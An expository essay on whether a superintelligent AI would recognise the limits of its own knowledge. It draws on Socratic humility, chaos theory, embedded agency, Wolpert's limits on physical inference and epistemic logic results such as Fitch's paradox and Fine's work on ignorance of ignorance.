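# Whether a superintelligent system would know the limits of its own knowledge

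## The question and the argument for a yes

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one, and people dispute whether it would know the limits of its own knowledge. Some argue that it would have to, because any rational learner, however capable, must come to realise that the world is larger than what it knows, and this would keep it from being too sure of itself. If they are right, intelligence itself brings some protection against overconfidence; otherwise engineers would have to build that protection in, and they might fail.

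A person can be ignorant without knowing it, and the standard illustration comes from Plato's *Apology*. Socrates tells a court that a friend once asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the priestess answered no. Socrates thought he was not wise at all, so he looked for someone wiser. He questioned a politician with a reputation for wisdom and concluded that neither of them knew anything worth much, but that the politician thought he did. Socrates claims an advantage over the politician "in just this little thing", that he does not think he knows what he does not know.

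Later tradition shortened this to "I know that I know nothing", a sentence that, as the encyclopedia article *I know that I know nothing* notes, does not appear in Plato in that form. Not thinking that one knows is a very weak condition, which even a stone meets. But Socrates also says that he was conscious of knowing practically nothing. This is a stronger claim because it is a judgement about his own state, and the argument requires a machine to make that kind of judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy*, some readers find in the story a "humility theory" of wisdom. The crudest version holds that people are wise if and only if they believe they are not. The philosopher Sharon Ryan objects that she correctly believes she is not wise, and that this belief does not make her wise.

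### Terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, describes a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". This description compares the system with people and doesn't require omniscience, or knowledge of every truth. A system could be far ahead of every living physicist and still have most of physics to learn. The research group AI Impacts makes the same distinction in the title of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*.

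A person knows something when they believe it, it is true, and they are not right merely by luck. Philosophers disagree about what the luck condition requires, but the argument does not depend on the answer. Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is likely but not certain. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about seven times in ten. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains three days in ten, anyone can do it by forecasting a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning, without learning anything about any particular day.

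A passenger who knows that she doesn't know when the last train leaves has a known gap, and she can look the time up. Another passenger is sure that it leaves at 23:10 because it did last month, but the railway has since changed the timetable. His gap is unnoticed. He has first-order ignorance (he does not know when the train leaves) and second-order ignorance (he does not know that he is ignorant of it). It is worse to lack the concept altogether, which philosophers call unawareness. A householder who has never heard of carbon monoxide may wake with a headache every morning and still be unable to ask whether the boiler is leaking it. Donald Rumsfeld's phrase "unknown unknowns", from a 2002 Pentagon briefing that *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* quotes, covers both unnoticed gaps and missing concepts. The second passenger can correct his mistake by checking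 the station board, but the householder needs someone to teach him about the gas first.

### The argument

No single text states the argument for a yes from beginning to end. Its parts lie scattered, the most useful of them in the work of two twentieth-century philosophers, Karl Popper and Donald Davidson, who were writing about human knowledge and animal minds. A reconstruction runs like this:

1. A learner has repeatedly met facts that it did not expect.
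2. Each surprise showed that its picture of the world at the time was incomplete.
3. Nothing marks its present picture as the last one.
4. So a rational learner expects that there is more it does not know.
5. So it should be less sure of its conclusions, and more careful in acting on them.

Davidson's essay *Rational Animals* gives the best support for the step from surprise to an incomplete picture. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. A loud noise could startle him even if he had no beliefs on the matter. But to be surprised about the coin, he has to compare what he believed with what he now finds and judge that his earlier belief was false. So he must already have the idea of a reality independent of his beliefs. Davidson goes further and argues that surprise about some things is necessary and sufficient for thought in general.

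Davidson thought that a mind needs language to grasp that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. Roskies, in *Davidson's Master Argument*, disagrees, citing experiments with infants. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen, put a second toy behind the same screen and then lowered the screen. The infants looked longer when only one toy was there. If, as Roskies argues, this already amounts to grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be, then doing so requires little of a mind, and it would be odd for a superintelligence to be unable to do it. But Davidson also allows that a creature can discriminate, generalise and change its behaviour to its own advantage without grasping this. A program that adjusts itself after every wrong prediction does that much, but good performance alone does not show whether it also represents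 itself as having been wrong.

A second complication is that being surprised does not always show overconfidence. Suppose a learner gives a credence of 0.9 to each of a hundred unrelated claims. If it is well calibrated, about ten will turn out false, give or take about three. Those ten failures show that its picture was incomplete, but not that it was too sure, because it had allowed for about that many. Thirty failures would show that it was too sure. The inference in the last step, from "there are things I do not know" to "I should be less sure", therefore works only for a learner whose credences do not already account for its ignorance.

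In the lecture *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*, Popper argues that nothing marks the present picture as the last. He cites the Greek poet Xenophanes, who wrote that a man might utter the final truth by chance and still not know that he had. Popper's modern example is Newton's physics, which survived such severe tests that Kant accepted its authority. Einstein later showed that it might still be mistaken. A very successful theory that is wrong somewhere can therefore look just like a finished one to the people who hold it.

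The last of the lecture's ten theses comes closer than anything else in print to the argument as a whole. Popper says that the more we learn about the world, the more "conscious, specific, and articulate" our knowledge of our own ignorance becomes. In another passage, reproduced in the mailing-list post *Re: Agnotology*, he adds that each solved problem also shows that what we thought was firm ground is unstable. His reason is that knowledge can only be finite while ignorance must be infinite. That reason is open to doubt, because an infinity of truths need not mean an infinity of ignorance. There are infinitely many truths about which whole numbers are even, and a child who has learned to look at the last digit is not ignorant of them in any way that matters. Popper also reaches the conclusion differently. He could not have accepted the fourth step as it stands, because it treats past surprises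 as making future ones probable, and the same lecture rejects the idea that we must support our theories with reasons that make them highly probable.

### Four claims in one

The argument is persuasive partly because it treats four claims as one: that the system is ignorant of something, that it knows this, that it can tell where its ignorance lies, and that this knowledge limits its confidence and its actions. Socrates' politician shows that someone can be ignorant without knowing it. The householder with the headache shows that someone can admit to ignorance in general without knowing where it lies. He would readily agree that there are things about his house he does not understand, but this would not lead him to suspect the boiler. When Popper says that our knowledge of our ignorance grows more specific, he is referring to problems we have learned to state, and the gas leak is not yet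 one of those.

The claim about conduct matters most for safety, but the example of Socrates supports it poorly. Later in the speech, Plato has him say that to fear death is to think one knows what one does not, since for all anyone knows death may be the greatest of blessings. Recognising his ignorance makes him bolder because it removes a reason to hold back, and he continues the questioning that has made him hated. A machine unsure whether an action would do harm could reason in the same way. To show that a less certain system would be more careful, the argument needs a further premise about what is at stake and which course is the cautious one.

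### What "must" could mean

The claim that a superintelligence would *necessarily* recognise its ignorance can be read in at least four ways. One is that a thinker that didn't recognise its ignorance would be logically impossible. Davidson's thesis about surprise comes closest to an argument for this, but it shows only that a thinker must have the idea of error. Someone can understand that he might be wrong about a coin without thinking that he is wrong about anything now.

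More plausibly, it is a requirement of rationality, because a learner that ignored how often it had been surprised would be reasoning badly. The inductive argument fits this reading best. But reasoners often violate such requirements, and the definition of superintelligence doesn't rule out a system that outperforms people in virtually every domain and still reasons badly about itself.

Or minds could learn in practice to recognize the limits of their knowledge as they become more capable. *A Critique of MIRI's The Problem*, a forum post that disputes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's warnings about AI, makes roughly this claim. It calls "Superwisdom", which it says includes self-awareness, an "architectural necessity" for a superintelligence that can improve itself. This is a prediction that only evidence about actual systems could confirm. Plato's anecdote about the craftsmen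 Socrates questioned points the other way. They knew many fine things that Socrates did not, but because they were good at their crafts, they thought they were also wise about the most important other matters. A machine with a long run of successes could plausibly make the same mistake.

On the weakest reading, a superintelligent system would recognise its ignorance only if its makers made sure it did. Schwitzgebel (2026) treats humility this way in *Humble Superintelligence*.

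### Two objections to the inductive step

Sometimes there is a way to tell that a picture is the last. A chess endgame table is a database of every legal position with a given set of pieces. For king and queen against a lone king, there are at most 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements, counting symmetrical ones as one. The program that builds the table works backwards, marking the positions in which Black is already checkmated, then those from which White can give mate at once, then those in which Black cannot avoid one of these, and so on until it can mark no more. The remaining positions are draws. Tables now cover all endings with up to seven pieces, with about 424 trillion positions for seven pieces alone.

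These tables surprised the experts a good deal as they appeared. Positions that players had taken for draws turned out to be wins, and some of the mates took more than five hundred moves. A learner who reasoned only from that record would go on expecting hidden wins in the seven-piece endings, and it would be wrong, because the list is exhaustive by construction and every verdict follows from the rules. A system that holds such a table, and has checked it, can rightly believe that it has nothing left to learn about who wins. (Even so, it has to know which game it is in. The tables assume that castling is no longer possible, and one that ignores the fifty-move rule will list as won some positions that are draws in tournament play.)

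The reply is that very little of the world is like this, and even most of chess is not. Researchers are still working on endings with eight pieces, and a game starts with thirty-two. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* puts the program Stockfish at a rating of 3545 and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, at 2839. By the standard formula, that gap would give Stockfish about 98 per cent of the points, yet it plays at that level without having solved the game. So a system can far outperform every human and still be far from solving its domain, even one with fixed rules and perfect information. The objection does show, however, that a history of surprises is not enough by itself. The argument also needs the premise that the learner's domain is open, which is a claim about the world of the kind AI researchers call the "big world hypothesis".

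The other objection concerns a learner who meets fewer and fewer surprises. Davidson retells a story by Donald Weiss about Arthur, a sort of superdog from another planet, who grows up alone on Earth and works metal by heating it and hammering it. One day he finds a new metal that he cannot work this way. Arthur paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. If he had never come across that metal, his rule about fire and hammering would have held year after year, and he might reasonably have concluded that there was nothing more to find out.

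A learner may meet fewer surprises because it has little left to learn or because it has stopped looking in new places. To tell which, it has to try something unfamiliar and see whether the surprises return. This is hard for a system that chooses its own tasks, because if it prefers work it does well, its choices alone will keep surprises rare. Greater intelligence helps only to a limited extent. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* compares intelligence to a searchlight for unknown unknowns, and doubts that the light grows brighter as fast as the distances between them grow.

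A lack of surprises is even more misleading when someone lacks the relevant concept. On Davidson's account, surprise requires a prior belief that turns out to be false, and a householder who has no concept of carbon monoxide has no beliefs about it. When the gas gives him headaches, he attributes them to bad sleep, and nothing that happens in the morning surprises him.

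## Why no system inside the world can know everything

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at a single instant. If it could also analyse all these data, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain" for it, and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Writers now usually call it Laplace's demon. If a superintelligence could become one, it would know everything, and the first of the four claims would fail.

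Laplace thought that human minds would always remain infinitely far from the intelligence he imagined, now called Laplace's demon. The demon needs complete data about the present, exact laws and unlimited computation. A real system's instruments have limited precision. The laws it uses have passed tests only under some conditions, as Newton's had before Einstein. And any computer it uses is a small part of the matter whose behaviour it has to compute.

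### Chaos and the price of a longer forecast

In a post for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson consider a superintelligence that has unlimited computing power and memory but must obey the laws of physics. They argue that it still could not foresee much of the future, because many systems are chaotic, meaning that small errors in the data describing them grow exponentially with time.

Suppose that the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If meteorologists measure the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely, their forecast stays useful for about twenty more days, because the smaller error takes about ten doublings (2^10 is 1,024) to reach the size of the original one. Adding another twenty days would require measurements a million times more precise than the original ones. Heninger and Johnson put the present limit at about ten days, after which a simulation does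 worse than a guess based on the historical climate of the place.

Perfect measurement would remove the problem, but nature does not seem to allow it. Heat disturbs every instrument, and by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle a particle cannot have both an exact position and an exact momentum. At the rate assumed above, an error the width of an atom would grow to a thousand kilometres in 53 doublings, or about three and a half months. (This is only a rough illustration, because errors in a real atmosphere do not grow at the same rate on every scale.)

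Much is still predictable. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next July, but a forecaster can predict the average July rainfall quite accurately. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems even the averages shift unpredictably. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too, since single neurons can behave chaotically, but they say nobody has settled whether the whole brain does.

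Readers of the AI Impacts post replied that intelligence is less about predicting the world than about pushing it where one wants it to go. One used the post's example of pinball to argue that a good player can't tell where the ball will be after twenty bounces, but can keep it in the part of the table where her next stroke will work. Another called chaotic systems "steerable" because a tiny push now makes a large difference later. Others answered that choosing the right push requires knowing the state of the system, and that control lapses as soon as one stops intervening.

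When errors double every two days, a system that checks the weather and corrects its course that often lets each error double only once, while one that waits thirty days lets it grow about 33,000-fold. Chaos therefore wouldn't necessarily make a superintelligence weak, because it could keep steering. But it still wouldn't know how things would have gone without its corrections. Steering may even hide this ignorance, because a system that constantly corrects its course seldom sees a long forecast go wrong.

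### Small agents in a big world

Chaos rules out Laplace's demon only if its data are imperfect, and Laplace supposed they were perfect. The demon's need for unlimited computation raises a different difficulty, which affects any embedded system, meaning one that is physically part of the world it tries to know.

Theorists have often avoided this difficulty by putting the learner outside the world. One example is AIXI, an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every environment a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, calls such agents "dualistic" and points out that they have to be larger than their environment.

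An agent is smaller than the environment that contains it, so its memory cannot record every detail of that environment. A ten-bit memory, for example, can hold 1,024 different records. If the rest of the world can be in 8,192 states, then on average eight states must share each record, and the agent cannot tell them apart by consulting its memory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) explains that because the agent is part of its environment, a complete model of the environment would have to include a complete model of the agent, which alone would be as big as the whole agent.

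Compression can help if the world is regular. Anyone who knows that a million lamps always blink in step needs to store the state of only one. How much an embedded system misses therefore depends on how much irregular detail surrounds it. In 2024 the AI researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is bigger than the agent. On this view, an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed way of acting and does better to keep adjusting an approximate one. Similarly, a traveller whose notebook is too small for a map of the whole country can sketch the district she is in and erase it when she moves on.

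*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical version of this idea. It defines an agent's capacity, *c*, as the greatest amount of information about its past that the agent can carry in its present state, and its error as the average gap between its predicted probabilities for the next observation and the true ones. In what the paper calls a *k*-complex environment, the smallest error an agent can achieve falls in proportion to 1/c^k. Cutting that error to a tenth takes ten times the capacity if *k* is 1, and a hundred times if *k* is one half. The error never reaches zero in either case. Such a world can also seem to keep changing even if its rules stay the same, because a small agent has to discard information that would have helped it later. The paper proposes this as a specification for test environments and does not prove that the real world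 meets it.

They also assume the limit on capacity. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, wanted the limit to follow from the agent's place in the world. They start from an environment that can carry out any computation and in which every part changes by the same rule, which depends only on the part's immediate neighbourhood. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in this grid can perform any computation a computer can. An agent is a finite patch of the grid. Some of its cells receive input, some give output, and the rest store its internal state, which the grid's ordinary rules update at each step.

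A larger patch gives the agent more capacity, but the agent is still constrained because a finite patch has finitely many states and the grid has no end. A patch with ten internal cells has 1,024 internal states. If its input stays the same, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and repeat itself from then on, so it cannot produce some patterns of behaviour. Lewandowski and colleagues add that an agent has a minimum size, so it cannot read arbitrarily small parts of its world, and that the environment may need several steps to carry out one step of the agent.

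The proof is sound, but the limit can be very distant. A patch with 300 internal cells has about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe, so it could run for longer than any period of practical interest without repeating a state. The theorem also relies on an unbounded environment. It shows that some limit always exists, whatever the capacity, but does not establish whether an agent would ever reach it.

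To show that an agent can always use more capacity, Lewandowski and colleagues define a quantity they call interactivity. It depends on algorithmic complexity, *K*, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. Interactivity is the complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus its complexity given the past:

I = K(future) − K(future | past)

An agent that outputs a thousand zeros scores close to 0, because a very short program produces them. An agent that outputs a thousand random coin flips also scores close to 0, because the flips have a *K* of about 1,000 bits both with and without access to the past, and the score is the difference. If the agent instead repeats a thousand random flips it has already produced, its future behaviour is just as complex, but a program that can read the past only needs to copy them, so the score is close to 1,000. High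 interactivity therefore requires behaviour that is both complex and predictable from experience.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach grows with its capacity, and that an agent trying to maximise its interactivity does worse if it ever stops learning. The second result depends on the agent's goal. A machine that only plays the chess endgame of king and queen against king, using a complete table, loses nothing if it stops learning, and the same might be true of a superintelligence with a narrow goal.

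No program can compute *K* in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues used prediction errors instead in their experiments. The agent had no outside world. One part, a neural network, chose a list of 1,000 numbers at each step, and another part tried to predict the lists to come. At each step, the researchers compared the errors of a frozen copy of the predictor with those of a copy that kept learning, and trained the network that chose the lists to widen the difference. Deep linear networks, whose layers only add and scale their inputs, sustained the difference by producing a slowly changing wave, and the difference was larger when they had more layers. Networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and are common in practice, soon collapsed into behaviour with no predictable structure. So a learner can be rewarded for learning endlessly and still be bad at it. However, the experiments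 were small, using networks with at most four layers, and the researchers say that instability in their training method could partly explain why the ReLU networks did worse.

### A question that no predictor gets right

The mathematician and physicist David Wolpert has an argument that also applies to Laplace's demon, which is not a patch of grid with a limited memory. The argument, in *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007), holds even if the predictor has unlimited computation and the universe runs like clockwork, without chaos or quantum effects. It requires only that the predictor be part of the universe it makes predictions about.

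Suppose someone wires a lamp to the predictor so that the lamp lights at noon if the predictor's answer at eleven was "no", and stays dark if the answer was "yes". At ten she asks the predictor whether the lamp will be lit at noon. Either answer will be wrong, and more computing power cannot help, because giving the answer makes it false.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives the general proof. Let *u* be a complete possible history of the universe. An "inference device" is a pair of functions of *u*, X and Y. X(u) is how someone has set up the device, including the question it has to answer, and Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ(u) be some fact about the universe, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, some setup guarantees a "yes" exactly when Γ(u)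 = γ. Now let Γ be Y, the device's own answer. To infer Y, the device would have to correctly answer whether Y(u) = −1. This is impossible, because it would have to answer 1 exactly when its answer is −1. So every device has something it cannot infer.

This definition of inferring is generous. Wolpert counts a device's answer as correct even if it is right by accident, so a stricter standard would only add to its failures. Giving the device a team of other predictors and an overseer to choose among them doesn't help either, because the whole team then counts as one device and the proof applies to it.

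A second theorem concerns two devices that people can set up independently of each other. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice is thinking "yes", while Alice has to say whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". Bob is right only if his answer matches hers, and Alice is right only if her answer is the opposite of his, so they cannot both be right. Therefore, among any number of such devices, at most one can infer all the others. If the world contained several superintelligences, at least some of them could not reliably predict all their rivals.

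The limit in the lamp example applies to thoughts as well as spoken answers. A predictor that answers aloud may know that it will say "yes" and that the lamp will stay dark, with only the wiring stopping it from saying so. But Wolpert's device can also be a mind whose conclusion is what it thinks, with the wiring running from the thought to the lamp. Forming no opinion would not help that mind either, because the lamp would stay dark without a "no" to trigger it, and the mind would have failed to predict that.

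The theorem cannot show that the missing knowledge matters. A bystander who reads the predictor's answer at eleven knows what the lamp will do, and the predictor can look at the lamp at noon. Wolpert says only that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense". His proof establishes that nothing inside the universe can be guaranteed to predict all of it, which is enough for the first claim. It gives no reason to expect such a predictor to fail at questions about medicine or war, unless the predictor's own answers affect the outcome as they do with the lamp.

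### What thinking alone cannot supply

A superintelligence might hope to make up for these limits by improving itself. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, asks how far a system could improve its predictions by changing only its own workings. He starts from Bayes' rule, which tells a reasoner how to revise its credences when new data arrive. For two rival hypotheses the rule takes this form:

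P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The left side gives the odds between the hypotheses after the data, and the last bracket gives the odds before. Suppose DNA from a crime scene fits two identical twins equally well. The middle bracket is then 1, so a detective who first thought the twins equally likely to be guilty must still think so. However clever she is, she needs other evidence to tell which twin is guilty, such as where each of them was that night.

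Benthall lists four things that a Bayesian reasoner could improve. It could calculate its updates more accurately, but only until they are perfect. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better prior credences, but without data it has no good reason to prefer other priors to the ones it has. Finally, it could use better data. Benthall sets no bound on this, but the system has to get the data from the world. The data also have to be informative, because even a perfect reasoner may predict worse than before if it learns from a biased sample.

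Benthall uses this against Bostrom's idea of an intelligence explosion. In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the resistance to improvement. If the system's own effort rises with its intelligence while resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall points out that if resistance rises in the same way, for instance because the easy discoveries come first, the rate of growth levels off towards a constant. He admits that this is not a decisive argument against an explosion. His limits don't show how far a given system is from reaching them, and a system that uses its data poorly can improve a lot before it needs more. But they do make it clear that without new evidence, even a superintelligence cannot work out a fact on which its existing evidence has no bearing, such as which twin did it.

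### Whether there is an "everything" to know

Omniscience may also be impossible for a logical rather than physical reason. The philosopher Patrick Grim has argued that there is no set of all truths, and therefore no complete collection of truths for an omniscient being to know.

His argument relies on a theorem of the nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor, that every set has more subsets than members. A set of three things, for example, has eight subsets, counting the empty set and the set itself. The theorem also holds for infinite sets, because pairing every member with a subset and leaving no subset out would lead to a contradiction. The members that do not belong to the subsets paired with them would form a subset, which would itself be paired with some member. That member would belong to this subset exactly if it did not, much as Wolpert's predictor would have to answer "yes"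 exactly when it answers "no".

Suppose there is a set T of all truths, and take any one of them, say that snow is white. For each subset of T, it is true either that the subset contains this truth or that it does not. This gives a different truth for every subset, so there are at least as many truths as subsets of T. But by Cantor's theorem, T has more subsets than members. T must therefore leave out some truths, which contradicts the assumption that it contains them all.

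A defender of omniscience can reply that knowing every truth does not require a set of all truths. On this view, a being is omniscient if, for any true proposition, the being knows it. Set theorists similarly say that every set has subsets, although standard set theory has no set of all sets. Philosophers of logic disagree about whether one can speak of "every" proposition without assuming a collection that contains them all, so Grim's argument is not a safe basis for the first claim.

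This argument would add little even if it succeeded, because it would count against an omniscient God as much as against a machine, and it would not identify any truth that a machine would miss. More specific logical limits come from Fitch's proof that if there are unknown truths, then some truths are unknowable, and from Gödel's theorems about what a formal system cannot prove. The physical arguments are already enough to show that a system with finite memory and imperfect instruments cannot know everything.

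### How far people are from the limits

So even a superintelligence would be ignorant of something, but it might still know much more than people do. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits, but argues that their existence does not show that humans are anywhere near them.

His best evidence comes from the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting contest led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Participants gave probabilities for events such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The organisers marked them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored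 0.25, against 0.37 for the rest. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had lowered their score to 0.07. They did better than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data, despite having no special expertise in most of the subjects.

They also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the ordinary participants predicted events 100 days ahead. If chaos had limited the ordinary participants, nobody could have tripled the range of their forecasts by thinking harder about public information. When errors double at a steady rate, each extra hundred days requires a huge gain in the precision of the data. The ordinary participants must mostly have been making poor use of the information already available to them.

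In an earlier study by Tetlock, experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political prediction. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task is impossible. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Perhaps no intellect could have foreseen those three conceptions, and perhaps a superintelligence could not foresee similar events today.

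But Sotala replies that a subject's predictability depends partly on who is trying to predict it. According to Klein, people who imagine how a situation will unfold can handle only about three causal factors and six steps, whereas computer models already include thousands of variables. Sotala expects that an AI able to combine such models flexibly could forecast some things that now look like chance, though he cannot say how many. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a theory and the instruments to go with it.

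## What logic says about knowing one's own ignorance

A system can be ignorant of something without knowing it, so the claim that a superintelligence would know of its own ignorance needs a separate argument. Epistemic logicians have worked out when being ignorant of something implies knowing that one is ignorant of it. Their answers depend on what they assume about how well a knower can examine its own mind.

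### Two principles of introspection

Logicians write Kp for "the agent knows that p", where p can be any proposition. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", three common assumptions about knowledge look like this:

- Truth: Kp → p
- Positive introspection: Kp → KKp
- Negative introspection: ¬Kp → K¬Kp

Logics of knowledge differ in which of three assumptions they make. The first is that nobody can know a falsehood. The second, positive introspection, is that whoever knows something knows that they know it, and the third, negative introspection, is that whoever does not know something knows that they do not know it. The logic called T contains only the first assumption, S4 adds positive introspection, and S5 adds negative introspection to S4. All three logics also assume logical omniscience, which means that the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, including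 every truth of logic. No person comes near this standard, but a superintelligence would presumably come nearer, so the idealisation suits it better.

Someone is ignorant whether p if they know neither p nor ¬p. The epistemic logic S5 includes the axiom of negative introspection, under which anyone who does not know something knows that they do not know it. Someone ignorant whether p therefore knows that they know neither p nor ¬p, which means they know that they are ignorant whether p. In S5, a superintelligence would recognise its own ignorance, but only because of this axiom. Anyone who doubts that a superintelligence would recognise its ignorance has the same reason to doubt the axiom.

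S5 describes some knowers well. Suppose a dealer draws a card and tells a player only that it is a heart. The player knows that she does not know which heart it is, because she knows all fifty-two cards and which of them the dealer's remark rules out. The domain is closed, and she fully understands the source of her information.

It describes the passenger with the out-of-date timetable badly. He is certain he knows that the last train leaves at 23:10, but it does not, and nobody can know a falsehood. By negative introspection he would then know that he does not know it, and so would believe that he does not, while also being certain that he does. A consistent reasoner in S5 can therefore never be confidently wrong in this way. To assume S5 of a superintelligence is to assume away the very overconfidence that people worry about. (Whether a program could even compute everything it does not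 know is a further difficulty, which belongs to computability theory.)

### A truth that its subject cannot know

One kind of ignorance is out of reach of self-knowledge in all three logics. Nobody can know a proposition of the form "p is true and I do not know it". The proof is short:

1. Suppose the agent does know it: K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
2. Whoever knows that two things are both true knows each of them, so Kp and K¬Kp.
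3. Whatever anyone knows is true, so K¬Kp gives ¬Kp.
4. The agent then both knows p and does not know p, which is a contradiction.

The logician Frederic Fitch published this proof in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), an anonymous referee had sent him the earliest version in 1945, and in 2005 scholars discovered that the referee was Alonzo Church. If K stands for "someone at some time knows", the proof shows that if there is a truth nobody ever knows, there is also a truth nobody could know, namely that the first is true and nobody ever knows it. This is a problem for philosophers who hold that every truth is knowable, because they then have to say that every truth is known. Some of them have changed the rules of logic to avoid this. The philosopher Robert Nozick denied the second step, but others have since built versions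 of the proof that don't use it.

Fitch's result is less dramatic for a single agent. If the train now leaves at 22:50, the passenger cannot know "it leaves at 22:50 and I do not know that it does", because knowing the first half would make the second half false. His wife can know this about him, and tomorrow he can know it about himself in the past tense. He can also know tonight that he does not know *whether* it leaves at 22:50. He then knows that one of the two possible answers is a truth he does not know, but he cannot tell which. Fitch's proof therefore allows a system to recognise a gap in its knowledge when it can state the question, and only rules out knowing the answer while the gap remains.

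### Ignorance at every order

A more surprising limit concerns ignorance about one's own ignorance. An agent has second-order ignorance if it does not know whether it is ignorant whether p. Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, proves that in S4 nobody can know that they are in this state. The proof goes in four steps:

1. Second-order ignorance implies first-order ignorance. Suppose the agent is not ignorant whether p, because it knows p. By positive introspection it knows that it knows p. It therefore knows that it is not ignorant whether p, and so it has no second-order ignorance either. The same reasoning applies if it knows ¬p.
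2. An agent with second-order ignorance is therefore ignorant whether p and does not know that it is. Fine calls this "Rumsfeld ignorance".
3. No agent can know that it has Rumsfeld ignorance. It would have to know "I am ignorant whether p, and I do not know that I am", and Fitch's proof excludes this, with "I am ignorant whether p" in the place of p.
4. An agent that knew of its second-order ignorance would also know what follows from it, including the Rumsfeld ignorance that step 3 shows to be unknowable. So it cannot know of its second-order ignorance.

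An agent with second-order ignorance thus does not know that it has this ignorance. It also cannot know that it lacks it, because no agent can know something false. The agent therefore has third-order ignorance, and the same argument extends to every higher order. In S4, then, an agent either knows whether p, is ignorant whether p and knows that it is, or is ignorant at every order.

The last condition needs only two possible worlds, and the passenger fits it. In world 1 the railway has changed the timetable, and in world 2 it has not. Let p be "the last train leaves at 23:10", which is true only in world 2. In a given world, an agent knows whatever is true in all the worlds its information there leaves open. In world 2 the passenger remembers the time correctly, so by ordinary standards he knows it, and only world 2 is open to him. In world 1 he cannot tell that the timetable has changed,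 so both worlds are open.

In world 2 he knows p, so he is not ignorant. In world 1 he is ignorant of whether p is true, because p is false in one of the worlds open to him and true in the other. To know in world 1 whether he is ignorant, he would have to be ignorant in both open worlds or in neither, but he is ignorant only in world 1. He therefore has second-order ignorance in world 1. He does not have it in world 2, so in world 1 he cannot tell whether he has it, and the same argument applies at every higher order.

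S5 excludes this model because it requires openness to run both ways. If world 2 is open from world 1, then world 1 must also be open from world 2. The passenger would then know in both worlds that he does not know the time, including the good case, where he does know it in the current model.

Fine calls second-order ignorance a "black hole" from which there is no escape. This is true only while the agent's information stays the same. If a porter tells a passenger "you don't know when your train leaves", the passenger learns that he is ignorant, so he is no longer second-order ignorant. But he could not have discovered the gap by reflecting on what he already knew.

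People cannot always discover their ignorance by listing every proposition they know. If neither p nor ¬p is on the list, they can apparently conclude that they are ignorant whether p. But Fine's theorem shows that this method sometimes fails, because they may be unable to know that the list is complete and correct. A computer can check whether a sentence is in its database, but the sentence may be false and therefore not knowledge. The passenger's list would likewise include 23:10, which he wrongly believes he knows.

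Fine also proves a version for lists of propositions, which bears on the argument from past surprises. A learner that has often been wrong seems entitled to conclude that there is an unnoticed gap somewhere among its present beliefs, even if it cannot say where. In S4, it can never know this about any finite list. Suppose the passenger knows that he has an unnoticed gap about at least one of two departure times. If the gap concerns the first, then for all he knows he has no gap there. In that possible case, he would know that the unnoticed gap concerned the second time, and the theorem for single propositions shows that nobody can know this. The same argument extends to longer lists by eliminating one item at a time.

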